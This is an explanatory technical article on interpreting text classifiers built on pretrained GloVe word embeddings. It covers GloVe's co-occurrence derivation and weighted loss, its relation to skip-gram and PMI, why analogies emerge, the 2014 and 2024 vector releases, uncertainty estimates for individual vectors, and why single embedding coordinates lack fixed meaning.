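# Interpretability of text classifiers built on pretrained word embeddings

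## Text classifiers with a pretrained embedding layer, and what it means to interpret them

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories, for example to sort news items by topic, filter spam or decide whether a film review is favourable. It has to turn words into numbers before it can calculate anything, and it commonly does this with word embeddings, also called word vectors. A word embedding is a list of numbers, typically 50 to 300, that represents one word wherever that word occurs. Developers often use pretrained embeddings instead of learning them from their own labelled examples. The standard source is GloVe (Global Vectors), a method that Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning published in 2014. GloVe works from counts of how often words occur near each other in a very large body of text, so words that appear in similar surroundings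 get similar vectors.

Interpreting such a classifier means finding out what it has learned and why it gives the outputs it does. In some ways these models are unusually easy to inspect. Their vocabulary is stored in a table with one row per word, and the simplest classifiers built on that table only average, multiply and add. But nobody assigned meanings to the numbers in the table, which were learned from text that the classifier's developer has usually never looked at.

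### From a review to a probability

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods, uses the example "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences with sentiment labels. The correct label is negative, but the survey's illustrative classifier gives that class a probability of only 0.18 and so predicts positive.

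A classifier with a pretrained embedding layer first splits the text into words and looks up each word's row number in a fixed vocabulary. The embedding layer is a matrix with one row per vocabulary word and one column per coordinate, and the row with that number is the word's vector. This lookup is equivalent to multiplying a row vector, with a 1 in the word's position and zeros everywhere else, by the matrix. A five-word text becomes five vectors of, say, 300 numbers each.

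Some words have no pretrained vector. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, found 2,317 such words among the 18,765 distinct words in a set of 10,662 film-review sentences, and gave them random vectors. Dorukbaşı and Türker (2026), in *Visibility Graph Representations of Word Embeddings for Text Classification*, leave such words out and represent a text with no known words as a vector of zeros.

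The classifier then has to combine the five vectors into one, a step that goes by the name of pooling. The simplest choice is the average. A weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$, both learned from the labelled examples, turn the average into a single score, the logit, and a fixed function squeezes the logit into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad z = w\cdot\bar{x} + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-z)}$$

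Here $x_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th word, $n$ the number of words, $z$ the logit and $p$ the probability. A logit of 0 means even odds. The 0.18 in the example corresponds to a logit of about −1.5 for the negative class. With more than two classes there is one logit per class, and the softmax function divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials.

Almost all the numbers in such a model are in the table. *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) describes a Stanford table of 1,291,146 words. At 300 numbers per word, the table has about 387 million numbers, while $w$ and $b$ together have 301. Training can leave the table unchanged (frozen embeddings) or adjust it along with the weights (fine-tuned embeddings).

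### Averaging, convolution and recurrence

Averaging classifiers can be shallow or deep. *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (Scherp, Diera and colleagues, 2022), a comparative review that now covers methods up to May 2026, describes both kinds. fastText and SWEM apply a linear layer directly to the pooled vectors, while the Deep Averaging Network inserts one to six further layers. All of them lose word order when they average, so "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" get the same vector.

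A one-layer convolutional network keeps some of the word order. In Kim's version, a filter is a set of weights that spans a few neighbouring words. A filter of width three over 300-number vectors has 900 weights. The network multiplies each weight by the matching number in the vectors of words one to three, sums the products, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. It then does the same for words two to four, and so on to the end of the text. The suspense-drama phrase has three such windows, the first being "handsome but unfulfilling". The network keeps only the highest value each filter produces. Kim used 100 filters each of widths three, four and five, so every text ends up as 300 numbers, whatever its length, and a softmax layer turns these into class probabilities.

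A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, processes the text one word at a time and keeps a running state, which is a list of numbers. At each word, it uses the word's vector and the current state to calculate how much of the old content to keep and how much new content to add. The state after the last word goes to the output layer. A bidirectional LSTM also processes the text from end to beginning. The LSTM is the hardest of the three designs to interpret because the effect of each word depends on everything before it.

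More complex architectures improve accuracy less than one might expect. In the results Scherp and colleagues collected for Kim's film-review sentences, the averaging models fastText and SWEM score 75.1% and 76.7%, two LSTMs with pretrained vectors score 77.3% and 77.7%, and two convolutional networks on GloVe score 77.8% and 81.0%. These numbers come from different papers with different tuning, so gaps of a point or two mean little. Logistic regression on weighted word counts, without any pretrained vectors, reaches 76.3%. Kim's own experiments test the contribution of pretrained vectors more directly, because the network stays the same. It scored 76.1% with randomly initialised vectors trained along with the rest of the network, and 81.0% with frozen vectors from word2vec, a method related to GloVe.

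### Four questions about one wrong prediction

People who ask why the classifier got the suspense drama wrong may want quite different things, and the word "interpretable" is used for all of them.

People interpreting a classifier may want to know what the vector of "unfulfilling" encodes. Perhaps one of its 300 coordinates, or a weighted combination of them, tracks disappointment, or perhaps the vector mostly reflects how rare the word is. This question is about the embedding table, so the answer is the same for every classifier that uses the table unchanged, and one can look for it without a classifier.

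Other questions concern what the whole classifier has learned, such as whether it treats "drama" as a favourable word in general, or which kinds of words move its output most. Madsen and colleagues call answers to these questions global explanations. They also include explanations of how a model relates words to each other, but for pretrained vectors it helps to treat those separately, because the embedding table exists before the classifier does.

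A local explanation concerns a single input. For example, it might show which words made the classifier label a five-word phrase positive, and how much each contributed. Most explanation tools for text produce local explanations, usually by giving each word a score, called an attribution, and colouring the text accordingly.

Someone who wants to repair the model will also want to know which data caused the behaviour. If the classifier treats "handsome" as praise, the cause could be the labelled examples or the much larger corpus used to train the word vectors. Some methods estimate which labelled examples influenced a given prediction. For the corpus, *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) presents a way to approximate how removing a small part of the text would change a measured bias in the vectors, such as a gender stereotype. One can then identify the documents that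 contribute most to that bias.

A classifier can be transparent on one of these questions but opaque on another. With plain averaging and a linear output, the formula above gives each word's exact share of the logit. But each share is a sum of 300 products, one for each unlabeled coordinate of the embedding.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Suppose an explanation tool marks "handsome" as the reason for the positive prediction. Most readers would accept that, since it is the only word of praise in the phrase. But if deleting "handsome" leaves the probability unchanged and deleting "drama" flips the prediction, the explanation is a poor account of what the classifier did, even though it is still convincing.

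Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's prediction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts these definitions, along with Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

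Jacovi and Goldberg give an invented case in which explanations help people without being faithful to the model. An explanation system highlights random content words in the input when the model's answer is correct, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with the better-looking highlights, and they make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model arrived at its answer. A study in which explanations help people therefore does not establish that the explanations are faithful. Asking people to rate the explanations does not establish it either, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model.

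Whether plausibility or faithfulness matters more depends on how the explanation is used. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a dangerous case in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome there. They argue that when designers call a model inherently interpretable, that claim also has to be verified. Simple classifiers on word vectors are often called inherently interpretable, and some of them are, at least in the sense that their arithmetic shows how much each word contributed to the prediction.

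### Where static vectors are still in use

GloVe vectors are static: "drama" has the same vector in a film review and in a complaint about a colleague. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, compute each word's vector from the text around it, and they have replaced static vectors in most classification. On the film reviews in the comparison by Scherp and colleagues, the transformer BERT reaches 86.6% and its successor DeBERTa 90.0%. The gap between static vectors and transformers is smaller where the topic of a text decides its label. On a standard collection of newsgroup posts, SWEM gets 85.2% and BERT 87.2%. But the gap can be wide on such tasks too. Dorukbaşı and Türker classified news items using a vocabulary of 1,500 words and got 80.9% with averaged GloVe vectors and 90.9% with BERT, in single runs.

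The usual argument for static vectors is that they need little computation, but so do traditional methods based on weighted word counts. Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025), in *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*, compared twelve classifiers on 22 datasets. Fine-tuned large language models scored highest on 21 of them but took on average 590 times as long as the traditional methods. Cunha and colleagues left out static vectors, noting that these can do worse than weighted word counts.

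Carlson and colleagues released the new GloVe vectors partly because the 2014 vectors lack words such as "covid". They say static vectors are still used in settings with few resources, in models that need little computation, and in work where interpretability is the aim. Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026) also find, in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, that static vectors are used where models must be small and fast, although the embedding table is often the largest part of such a model.

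Some newer static tables are made from transformers. Model2Vec, a software package with a release in August 2026, runs each vocabulary entry through a transformer that produces sentence embeddings, stores the vectors after some post-processing, and discards the transformer. The project's own page, minishlab's *Fast State-of-the-Art Static Embeddings*, reports a size of about 30 megabytes for the best model and a speedup of up to 500 times, with a small loss in performance. Since February 2025 the package has also trained classifiers on these tables. Wada and colleagues use a slower method in *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025). According to *StaRSE* (2026), they collect many occurrences of a word, run each through a transformer in its context, and average the results. A classifier built on one of these tables has the same structure as one built on GloVe, so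 the same methods can score its words. Tracing a vector back to its source is harder, because the vector comes from a trained transformer rather than from a table of counts, as in GloVe.

Social scientists use static word vectors as measuring instruments. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) lists studies that use the distances between groups of words to measure gender defaults in internet English or ethnic stereotypes over a century, and *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) applies historical word vectors to Japanese material. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, explains that static vectors are appealing because a researcher can define a direction in the space, place words along it and interpret it from the nearby words. The drawback is that one vector blends all the senses of a word.

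Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, apply the method to 44,813 hate-speech ratings of online comments. They represented each comment by a weighted average of its GloVe vectors, compressed each average to 62 numbers and fitted a linear regression, which accounted for 66% of the variation in the ratings. Then they translated the regression weights back into a direction among the word vectors. Slurs and words for vermin lay towards one end, and words such as "acclaimed" and "songwriter" towards the other. They also found that the direction differed slightly between white raters and raters of colour. This difference reappeared with another GloVe table, but the words near it changed. They therefore advise readers to treat such lists of neighbouring words as exploratory maps of one table.

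## How GloVe turns co-occurrence counts into vectors

GloVe uses two programs. The first counts co-occurrences in a single pass through the text. The second fits vectors that reproduce the logarithms of those counts as closely as possible. Its only input is the counts, so all the information in a GloVe vector must come from them.

### Counting neighbours

In *GloVe*, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) lowercased the text for most of their corpora, kept the 400,000 most frequent words and looked at the ten words on either side of each occurrence. A neighbour $d$ words away adds $1/d$ to the pair's count, because distant words are usually less related. In the sentence "steam is water in the form of gas", the pair "steam" and "water" gains 1/2, while "steam" and "gas" gains 1/7.

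The totals go into a matrix $X$, where $X_{ij}$ is the weighted number of times word $j$ occurs in the window around word $i$. The window is the same on both sides, so $X_{ij}$ equals $X_{ji}$ and the matrix doesn't record which word came first. A vocabulary of 400,000 words gives 160 billion cells, most of them empty. In the corpora Pennington and colleagues examined, 75 to 95% of the cells were zero.

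The width of the window affects what the vectors encode. Narrow windows worked better for grammatical analogies ("dance" is to "dancing" as "fly" is to "flying"), and wide ones for analogies about people and places. Grammar depends mostly on the words immediately around a word, while clues to its topic can be further away.

### From ratios to a dot product

Dividing a row of $X$ by its total, $X_i$, gives the probability $P_{ik} = X_{ik}/X_i$ that a neighbour of word $i$ is word $k$. Pennington and colleagues illustrate their reasoning with the neighbours of "ice" and "steam" in a corpus of 6 billion words:

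| Neighbour $k$ | Probability near "ice" | Probability near "steam" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| solid | 0.00019 | 0.000022 | 8.9 |
| gas | 0.000066 | 0.00078 | 0.085 |
| water | 0.0030 | 0.0022 | 1.36 |
| fashion | 0.000017 | 0.000018 | 0.96 |

Co-occurrence probabilities alone are a poor guide to what distinguishes "ice" from "steam". "Water" is about sixteen times as common near "ice" as "solid" is, but it is also common near "steam". The ratio of a word's probability near "ice" to its probability near "steam" is large for "solid", small for "gas", and close to 1 for words related to both or neither. Pennington and colleagues therefore wanted vectors that encode these ratios.

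They gave each word two vectors, $w_i$ for its role as the word in the middle of the window and $\tilde{w}_i$ for its role as a neighbour, and looked for a function $F$ that calculates the ratio from three of them:

$$F(w_i, w_j, \tilde{w}_k) = \frac{P_{ik}}{P_{jk}}$$

Very many functions could do this, so they narrowed the choice step by step. The ratio compares two words, and the natural way to compare two vectors is to subtract one from the other, so $F$ should depend only on $w_i - w_j$ and $\tilde{w}_k$. The right-hand side is a single number, whereas these are vectors. A neural network could convert one into the other but would obscure the linear structure they were after. They took the dot product instead, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results:

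$$F\big((w_i - w_j)\cdot\tilde{w}_k\big) = \frac{P_{ik}}{P_{jk}}$$

The next requirement comes from symmetry. If "solid" is a neighbour of "ice", then "ice" is a neighbour of "solid", so exchanging the two roles should leave the model unchanged. To get there, they first required $F$ to turn a difference into a quotient, $F(a-b) = F(a)/F(b)$. The exponential function does this, and it gives

$$w_i\cdot\tilde{w}_k = \log P_{ik} = \log X_{ik} - \log X_i$$

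The term $\log X_i$ still spoils the symmetry, because it belongs to word $i$ alone. But it is the same for every neighbour $k$, so a constant $b_i$ can take its place. Adding a matching constant $\tilde{b}_k$ for the neighbour completes the model:

$$w_i\cdot\tilde{w}_k + b_i + \tilde{b}_k = \log X_{ik}$$

Subtracting the equation for "steam" from the one for "ice" recovers the ratios. If the constants equal the logarithms of the row totals, the dot products of the difference vector $w_{ice} - w_{steam}$ with the context vectors are the logarithms of the ratios in the table: 2.19 for "solid", −2.47 for "gas", 0.31 for "water" and −0.04 for "fashion". Training does not force the constants to take those values, but any deviation shifts all four dot products by the same amount.

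This derivation is a series of design decisions. It explains why the model has its form but does not prove that the resulting vectors capture meaning.

### The weighted loss, with one term worked out

No set of 300-number vectors can satisfy billions of such equations exactly. GloVe minimises the sum of the squared errors, with a weight for each pair of words:

$$J = \sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\,\big(w_i\cdot\tilde{w}_j + b_i + \tilde{b}_j - \log X_{ij}\big)^2$$

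$$f(x) = \min\big(1,\ (x/100)^{3/4}\big)$$

The weight rises with the count because small counts are noisy. It stops rising at 100 so that pairs involving words like "the" do not dominate. Pennington and colleagues found that an exponent of 3/4 worked slightly better than 1, though the choice has no theoretical basis.

Suppose two words have a count of 16 and, partway through training, their vectors have only two coordinates: $w_i = (0.5, -1.0)$ and $\tilde{w}_j = (1.2, 0.4)$. Their dot product is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, and adding the constants 1.1 and 0.9 gives the model's value, 2.2. The target is $\log 16 = 2.77$, so the error is −0.57 and its square is 0.328. The weight is $0.16^{3/4} = 0.253$, so the pair adds $0.253 \times 0.328 = 0.083$ to the loss. A plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.05 would move $w_i$ to about $(0.517, -0.994)$, raising the dot product to 0.223. The same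 error would add only 0.010 to the loss for a pair with a count of 1, and the full 0.328 for a pair with a count of 100 or more.

A count of zero has no logarithm, but $f(0) = 0$, and $f$ falls fast enough near zero for its product with the squared error to vanish. Training can therefore skip the empty cells, which saves a lot of computation. As a result, GloVe doesn't directly constrain the dot product of two words that never occur together, and only their relations to other words determine it.

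Training starts from random vectors and samples the non-empty cells of $X$ at random, making 100 passes for 300-dimensional vectors. It produces two vectors for each word, $w_i$ and $\tilde{w}_i$. When $X$ is symmetric, the two sets are equivalent and differ only because of their random starting values. Pennington and colleagues release the sum $w_i + \tilde{w}_i$, reasoning that combining several trained versions of a network often reduces noise. They report that summing improves performance slightly, with the largest gain on semantic analogies.

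The sum has a cost for interpretation. The dot product of two released vectors is a sum of four dot products:

$$(w_i + \tilde{w}_i)\cdot(w_j + \tilde{w}_j) = w_i\cdot\tilde{w}_j + \tilde{w}_i\cdot w_j + w_i\cdot w_j + \tilde{w}_i\cdot\tilde{w}_j$$

GloVe trains a word vector and a context vector for each word, and the released vector is their sum. The dot product of two words' released vectors is therefore the sum of four dot products. Two of these pair one word's word vector with the other's context vector, and training fits each of them, plus bias constants, to the log of the words' co-occurrence count. The other two pair the two word vectors and the two context vectors, and training doesn't fit these to anything. So although the released vectors are derived from log counts, one cannot read a log count directly from them, or recover a word's two original vectors from their sum alone.

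### Skip-gram and pointwise mutual information

The best-known alternative to GloVe is skip-gram, one of the methods in the word2vec package. Instead of fitting a table, it moves a window through the text and adjusts the vectors so that each word predicts its neighbours. Pennington and colleagues point out that grouping skip-gram's training steps by word pair gives each pair a weight of $X_{ij}$. Both methods therefore depend on the text only through co-occurrence counts.

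Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what the usual form of skip-gram aims at. For every observed pair of a word $w$ and a context word $c$, training pushes their dot product $x$ up. It also draws $k$ context words at random, in proportion to their frequency, and pushes their dot products with $w$ down. Let $\#(w,c)$ be the number of observed pairs, $\#(w)$ and $\#(c)$ the totals for each word, and $|D|$ the number of all pairs. The upward and downward pushes balance when

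$$\#(w,c)\,\sigma(-x) = k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\sigma(x), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Since $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x) = e^x$, the solution is

$$x = \log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)} - \log k$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than they would by chance. If a word takes part in 1,000 of a million pairs and a context word in 2,000, chance would produce 2 joint occurrences. If the two words occur together 20 times, the PMI is $\log 10$, or 2.30. With $k = 5$, the target dot product for skip-gram is $2.30 - \log 5$, or 0.69.

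GloVe's target differs from this only by terms that belong to one word or to the whole corpus:

$$\log X_{ij} = \mathrm{PMI}_{ij} + \log X_i + \log X_j - \log X_{total}$$

GloVe's constants can absorb the last three terms, which leaves the PMI for the dot product. The main remaining difference is that skip-gram's random draws push apart words that never occur together, while GloVe leaves those pairs out. In practice the two methods give similar results. Trained on the same 6 billion words, GloVe answered 71.7% of a standard set of analogy questions correctly and skip-gram 69.1%.

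Levy and Goldberg's solution assumes vectors long enough to fit every pair perfectly. Real vectors are much shorter than the vocabulary, so training has to compromise, and for a decade nobody could say exactly which compromise skip-gram reached. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, gave an answer for a close approximation of it. They simplified the loss to a polynomial, used one vector per word instead of two, and chose the weights so that all pairs count equally. The target then becomes

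$$M^*_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is now the probability that two words occur together and $P_i$ the probability of a single word. For pairs close to chance level, this is nearly the same as the PMI. But for words that never occur together it equals −2, while their PMI is minus infinity.

A symmetric table like $M^*$ is a weighted sum of patterns, called eigenvectors, that each assign one number to every word. Karkada and colleagues proved that the simplified model learns the patterns with the largest weights, one after another, until it has used all its dimensions. On 2 billion words of Wikipedia, the first three patterns corresponded to biography, government and geography. By the hundredth pattern, the most typical words no longer had an obvious theme.

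Karkada and colleagues also factorised several tables directly, without gradual training. Using $M^*$ gave 66.3% on the analogy questions, close to word2vec's 68.0%. The best least-squares fit to the plain PMI table gave 8.4%, because rare pairs with extreme values took up most of its capacity. GloVe's weighting function guards against the same problem. However, they did not test GloVe, and their solution does not apply to it because their formula does not cover the way GloVe's weights vary from pair to pair.

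### Why analogies come out as differences

The analogy questions have the form "Athens is to Greece as Berlin is to what?" The standard method calculates $w_{Greece} - w_{Athens} + w_{Berlin}$ and picks the word with the nearest vector. Only an exact match counts as correct. With vectors trained on 42 billion words of web text, Pennington and colleagues got 75% of 19,544 questions right.

GloVe's derivation partly explains why analogous word pairs have similar vector differences. The Stanford NLP Group explains on the project's page that the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so ratios of probabilities become differences of vectors. Suppose that "he" is more common near "king" than near "queen" by the same factor by which it is more common near "man" than near "woman", and that the two ratios also match for every other context word. Then $w_{king} - w_{queen}$ and $w_{man}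 - w_{woman}$ have the same dot products with all context vectors, apart from a constant, and if the model fits well, the two differences will be almost equal.

That does not explain why the factors should match. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) objects that earlier theories largely assume this match and do not specify how many dimensions an analogy needs. The paper's model describes each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and male or female. Each attribute changes the chance of two words occurring together by its own factor, independently of the others.

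For example, suppose that sharing the royal attribute multiplies two words' chance of co-occurring by 1.8 and differing in it multiplies the chance by 0.2, while the factors for gender are 1.5 and 0.5. Relative to chance, "prince" then occurs near "king" $1.8 \times 1.5 = 2.7$ times as often, near "queen" 0.9 times, near "man" 0.3 times and near "woman" 0.1 times. The difference between the values for "king" and "queen" is 1.8, but the difference between those for "man" and "woman" is only 0.2. If we take natural logarithms first, both differences are 1.10, because both ratios are 3.

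In general, the logarithm turns a product of factors into a sum with one term per attribute. Changing an attribute then adds the same vector to any word, regardless of its other attributes, and analogies become exact once the vectors have about as many dimensions as there are attributes. Without the logarithm, combinations of attributes produce their own patterns, and analogies hold only under narrow conditions. Korchinski and colleagues found that, on Wikipedia text, vectors built from log ratios solved more analogies than vectors built from the ratios themselves. The accuracy of the log-ratio vectors also levelled off as dimensions were added, as the model predicts.

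Korchinski and colleagues mention that the model leaves out, among other things, words with several senses, such as "bank", and attributes that form hierarchies. Real difference vectors are also much noisier than the model suggests. Karkada and colleagues collected differences for many pairs with the same relation, such as "went" minus "going", and found one shared component plus what looked like random noise. A few of the strongest patterns in $M^*$ supplied most of the shared component. Adding dimensions at first captured more of this component, but later added mostly noise. The direction from "man" to "woman" is therefore best understood as an average over many pairs, and any single pair follows it only loosely.

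### Removing the pairs from the text

Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, removed the joint occurrences of word pairs such as "king" and "queen" from the training data. The analogies still held, and they concluded that these co-occurrences are not the main source of the link between the paired words.

Korchinski and colleagues repeated the test on a table of Wikipedia co-occurrence counts. For one family of analogies at a time, they set the counts for all matching pairs to zero, and accuracy fell very little. Their model explains why. Eight attributes give 256 possible words and a table of 65,536 cells, of which only 256 join two words that differ only in gender. Deleting those cells hardly affects the main patterns, because gender also influences how "king" and "queen" co-occur with every other word. At high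 dimensions, though, the deletion adds noise that eventually lowers accuracy on analogies.

The effect extends beyond opposites. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that the vectors of the twelve months form a circle, and proved that they should if the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them. The circle persisted at moderate dimensions when they removed every sentence that mentions two months. Many other words vary with the season, and these are enough to order the months. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the approach to taxonomies, using the observation that words co-occur less the further apart they are in WordNet, a dictionary-like database.

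Someone interpreting a classifier can therefore rarely trace a direction in the embedding space to a specific source passage. A search would find sentences that contributed to the relation between "king" and "queen", but GloVe could have learned the relation without any one of them.

### The vectors of 2014 and 2024

Most published work uses the GloVe vectors from 2014. The Stanford NLP Group distributes four sets from that period, each trained on a different corpus. The smallest corpus has 6 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) from Wikipedia and Gigaword, a collection of newswire text. Another has 27 billion tokens from Twitter posts, and the other two have 42 billion and 840 billion tokens from web pages. Nobody carefully recorded the exact versions of the data or the preprocessing.

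Carlson and colleagues documented two sets of 2024 GloVe vectors. The first was trained on 11.9 billion tokens from a July 2024 copy of Wikipedia and the fifth edition of Gigaword, a news archive. Wikipedia had roughly doubled in size since 2014, so they included Gigaword twice to restore the balance between the two sources. Gigaword makes up about 74% of this corpus and covers 1994 to 2010, so most of the training text is news from before 2011. The second set was trained on a 220-billion-token subset of Dolma, a public collection for training language models. Most of that subset comes from web pages and Reddit, with a small share from books.

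Carlson and colleagues report the tokenizer, the random seeds and the training settings, which largely match those used in 2014. They kept every word that occurs at least 20 times in the Wikipedia and Gigaword corpus. The new vocabulary has over 700,000 words that the old one lacked, including "covid", "brexit" and "chatbot". A classifier built on the 2014 table has no pretrained information about these words.

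The new vectors are not better across the board. These are the results for vectors of 300 numbers:

| Test | 2014, Wikipedia and Gigaword | 2024, Wikipedia and Gigaword | 2024, Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google analogies (accuracy) | 71.7% | 71.8% | 70.8% |
| MSR grammatical analogies (accuracy) | 61.4% | 59.4% | 62.3% |
| SimLex999 similarity (correlation with people's ratings) | 0.371 | 0.338 | 0.270 |
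| MEN relatedness (correlation with people's ratings) | 0.737 | 0.690 | 0.651 |
| Finding names in news, 2003 test (F1 score) | 90.6 | 90.7 | 90.1 |
| Finding names in world news of 2023 (F1 score) | 84.5 | 84.9 | 86.2 |
| Finding rare names in social media (F1 score) | 36.6 | 37.2 | 39.4 |

The name-finding tests are the closest to text classification, and Carlson and colleagues kept the vectors frozen in them. The new vectors do better mainly on recent and informal text, most clearly when trained on Dolma. Their similarity scores match human ratings less closely. The Dolma vectors' ten largest errors were all pairs of opposites, such as "agree" and "argue", that were scored as too similar. GloVe learns only from which words occur near each other, and opposites often have the same neighbours. This matters for sentiment classifiers, which need to distinguish opposites.

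### How certain is a single vector?

GloVe assigns a vector of 300 numbers to a word that occurs 20 times, just as it does to a word that occurs a million times, and the released file doesn't indicate which is which. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2024) introduces GloVe-V, a method for estimating the error of each vector.

The method uses the fact that GloVe's loss becomes simple if one holds the context vectors and the constants fixed at their final values. Each word's vector is then the solution to a separate weighted regression. The logged counts in the word's row of $X$, less the constants, are the outcomes. The context vectors are the predictors, and the 300 numbers of the word vector are the coefficients. Standard statistics gives the uncertainty of such coefficients as a covariance matrix:

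$$\Sigma_i = \sigma_i^2\Big(\sum_{j} f(X_{ij})\,\tilde{w}_j\tilde{w}_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The sum runs over all words that occur near word $i$, and $\sigma_i^2$ measures how badly the vector reproduces that word's log counts. More neighbours and higher counts make the sum larger and the uncertainty smaller.

Vallebueno and colleagues applied this to a corpus of American English from 1900 to 1999. Frequent words like "she" and "large" had well-determined positions, while "rigs" and "illumination" did not. They then ranked healthcare occupations by their similarity to "doctor". The differences among the top three were not statistically significant, and neither were those among places four to ten. For instance, the difference between "surgeon" and "dentist" had a p-value of 0.10. People often use lists of nearest neighbours to explain what a vector means, but the order of such a list may be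 partly noise.

The same calculation extends to a classifier. In an averaging model with output weights $u$, word $i$ contributes $u\cdot w_i/n$ to the logit of a text of $n$ words. With the output weights held fixed, the variance of this contribution due to uncertainty in $w_i$ is $u^{\top}\Sigma_i u/n^2$.

GloVe-V can estimate uncertainty only for words that have more distinct neighbours than their vectors have dimensions. In a collection of New York Times articles, it covered 96% of words with 50-number vectors but only 36% with 300-number vectors. It applies to $w_i$ alone, not to the sum that Pennington and colleagues release. It also holds the choice of documents, the training settings and the context vectors fixed, so the true uncertainty can be larger. For example, a word that occurs often but in only a few documents may have a low uncertainty estimate even though removing one of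 those documents would change its vector a lot.

### From a vector back to the text

The regression also shows how far one can trace a vector to its sources. With the context vectors and constants held fixed, the best vector for a word is a weighted sum of its adjusted log counts, so one can calculate how much each neighbour contributes. Each count is a sum over places in the corpus, which a search can list. For "unfulfilling", one could find which neighbours contribute to its vector in a given direction, then read the sentences where they occur together. Methods that estimate how whole documents influence social stereotypes in the vectors also rely on holding the context vectors and constants fixed.

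GloVe's training target is the logarithm of the co-occurrence count, so a single passage affects the target more for rare word pairs than for common ones. Removing ten co-occurrences from a count of 20 lowers the target by 0.69, but removing ten from a count of 1,010 lowers it by only 0.01. A handful of documents can therefore shape the vector of a rare word, while the vector of a common word usually can't be traced to particular documents.

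All this requires the count matrix, which a user of the downloaded vectors would have to rebuild from the corpus. The documentation for the 2024 vectors makes that feasible, at least for someone with access to the same text, but rebuilding the matrix for the 2014 vectors would involve guesswork about the data. Even a rebuilt matrix merges all senses of a word and all documents, and it leaves out word order, so it cannot show whether "not" came before or after "good".

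The tracing is also incomplete in principle because the context vectors depend on the whole corpus, so removing one document and fully retraining can shift every vector slightly. The tracing doesn't give meaning to individual coordinates either, because rotating all the vectors together preserves every dot product and therefore the fit to the counts.

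## What one coordinate of a word vector means, and attempts to give coordinates names

GloVe's training objective gives no meaning to any of the 300 coordinates in a word vector, and researchers who looked for meanings in the trained coordinates mostly failed to find them. If each coordinate did have a meaning, for example if coordinate 137 rose with disappointment, one could read a sentiment classifier's weights as reasons for its predictions. Other researchers have rebuilt the vectors so that every coordinate has a name. This usually reduces classification accuracy only slightly, but the names are not always right.

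### The rotation argument

The GloVe loss depends on the vectors only through their dot products $w_i\cdot\tilde{w}_j$. Its other inputs are the co-occurrence counts and the learned bias terms $b_i$ and $\tilde{b}_j$. Two tables of vectors with the same dot products and bias terms therefore have the same loss, however much their coordinates differ.

Such tables are easy to make. Take any invertible matrix $A$ with 300 rows and columns (invertible means that a second matrix, $A^{-1}$, undoes its effect). Multiply every word vector by $A$ and every context vector by the transpose of $A^{-1}$, written $A^{-\top}$. The two changes cancel:

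$$(Aw_i)\cdot(A^{-\top}\tilde{w}_j) = w_i^{\top}A^{\top}A^{-\top}\tilde{w}_j = w_i\cdot\tilde{w}_j$$

Column 137 of the new table is a mixture of all 300 old columns, yet the loss is exactly the same. The objective does not favour the old column over the new one, so any meaning in column 137 must have come from something other than the objective.

Rotating word and context vectors together changes their coordinates but not their dot products. For example, the word vector $(0.5, -1.0)$ and the context vector $(1.2, 0.4)$ have a dot product of 0.2. Rotating both by about 53 degrees gives $(1.1, -0.2)$ and $(0.4, 1.2)$, whose dot product is still $0.44 - 0.24 = 0.2$. The word's second coordinate was the larger of its two in magnitude and is now close to zero.

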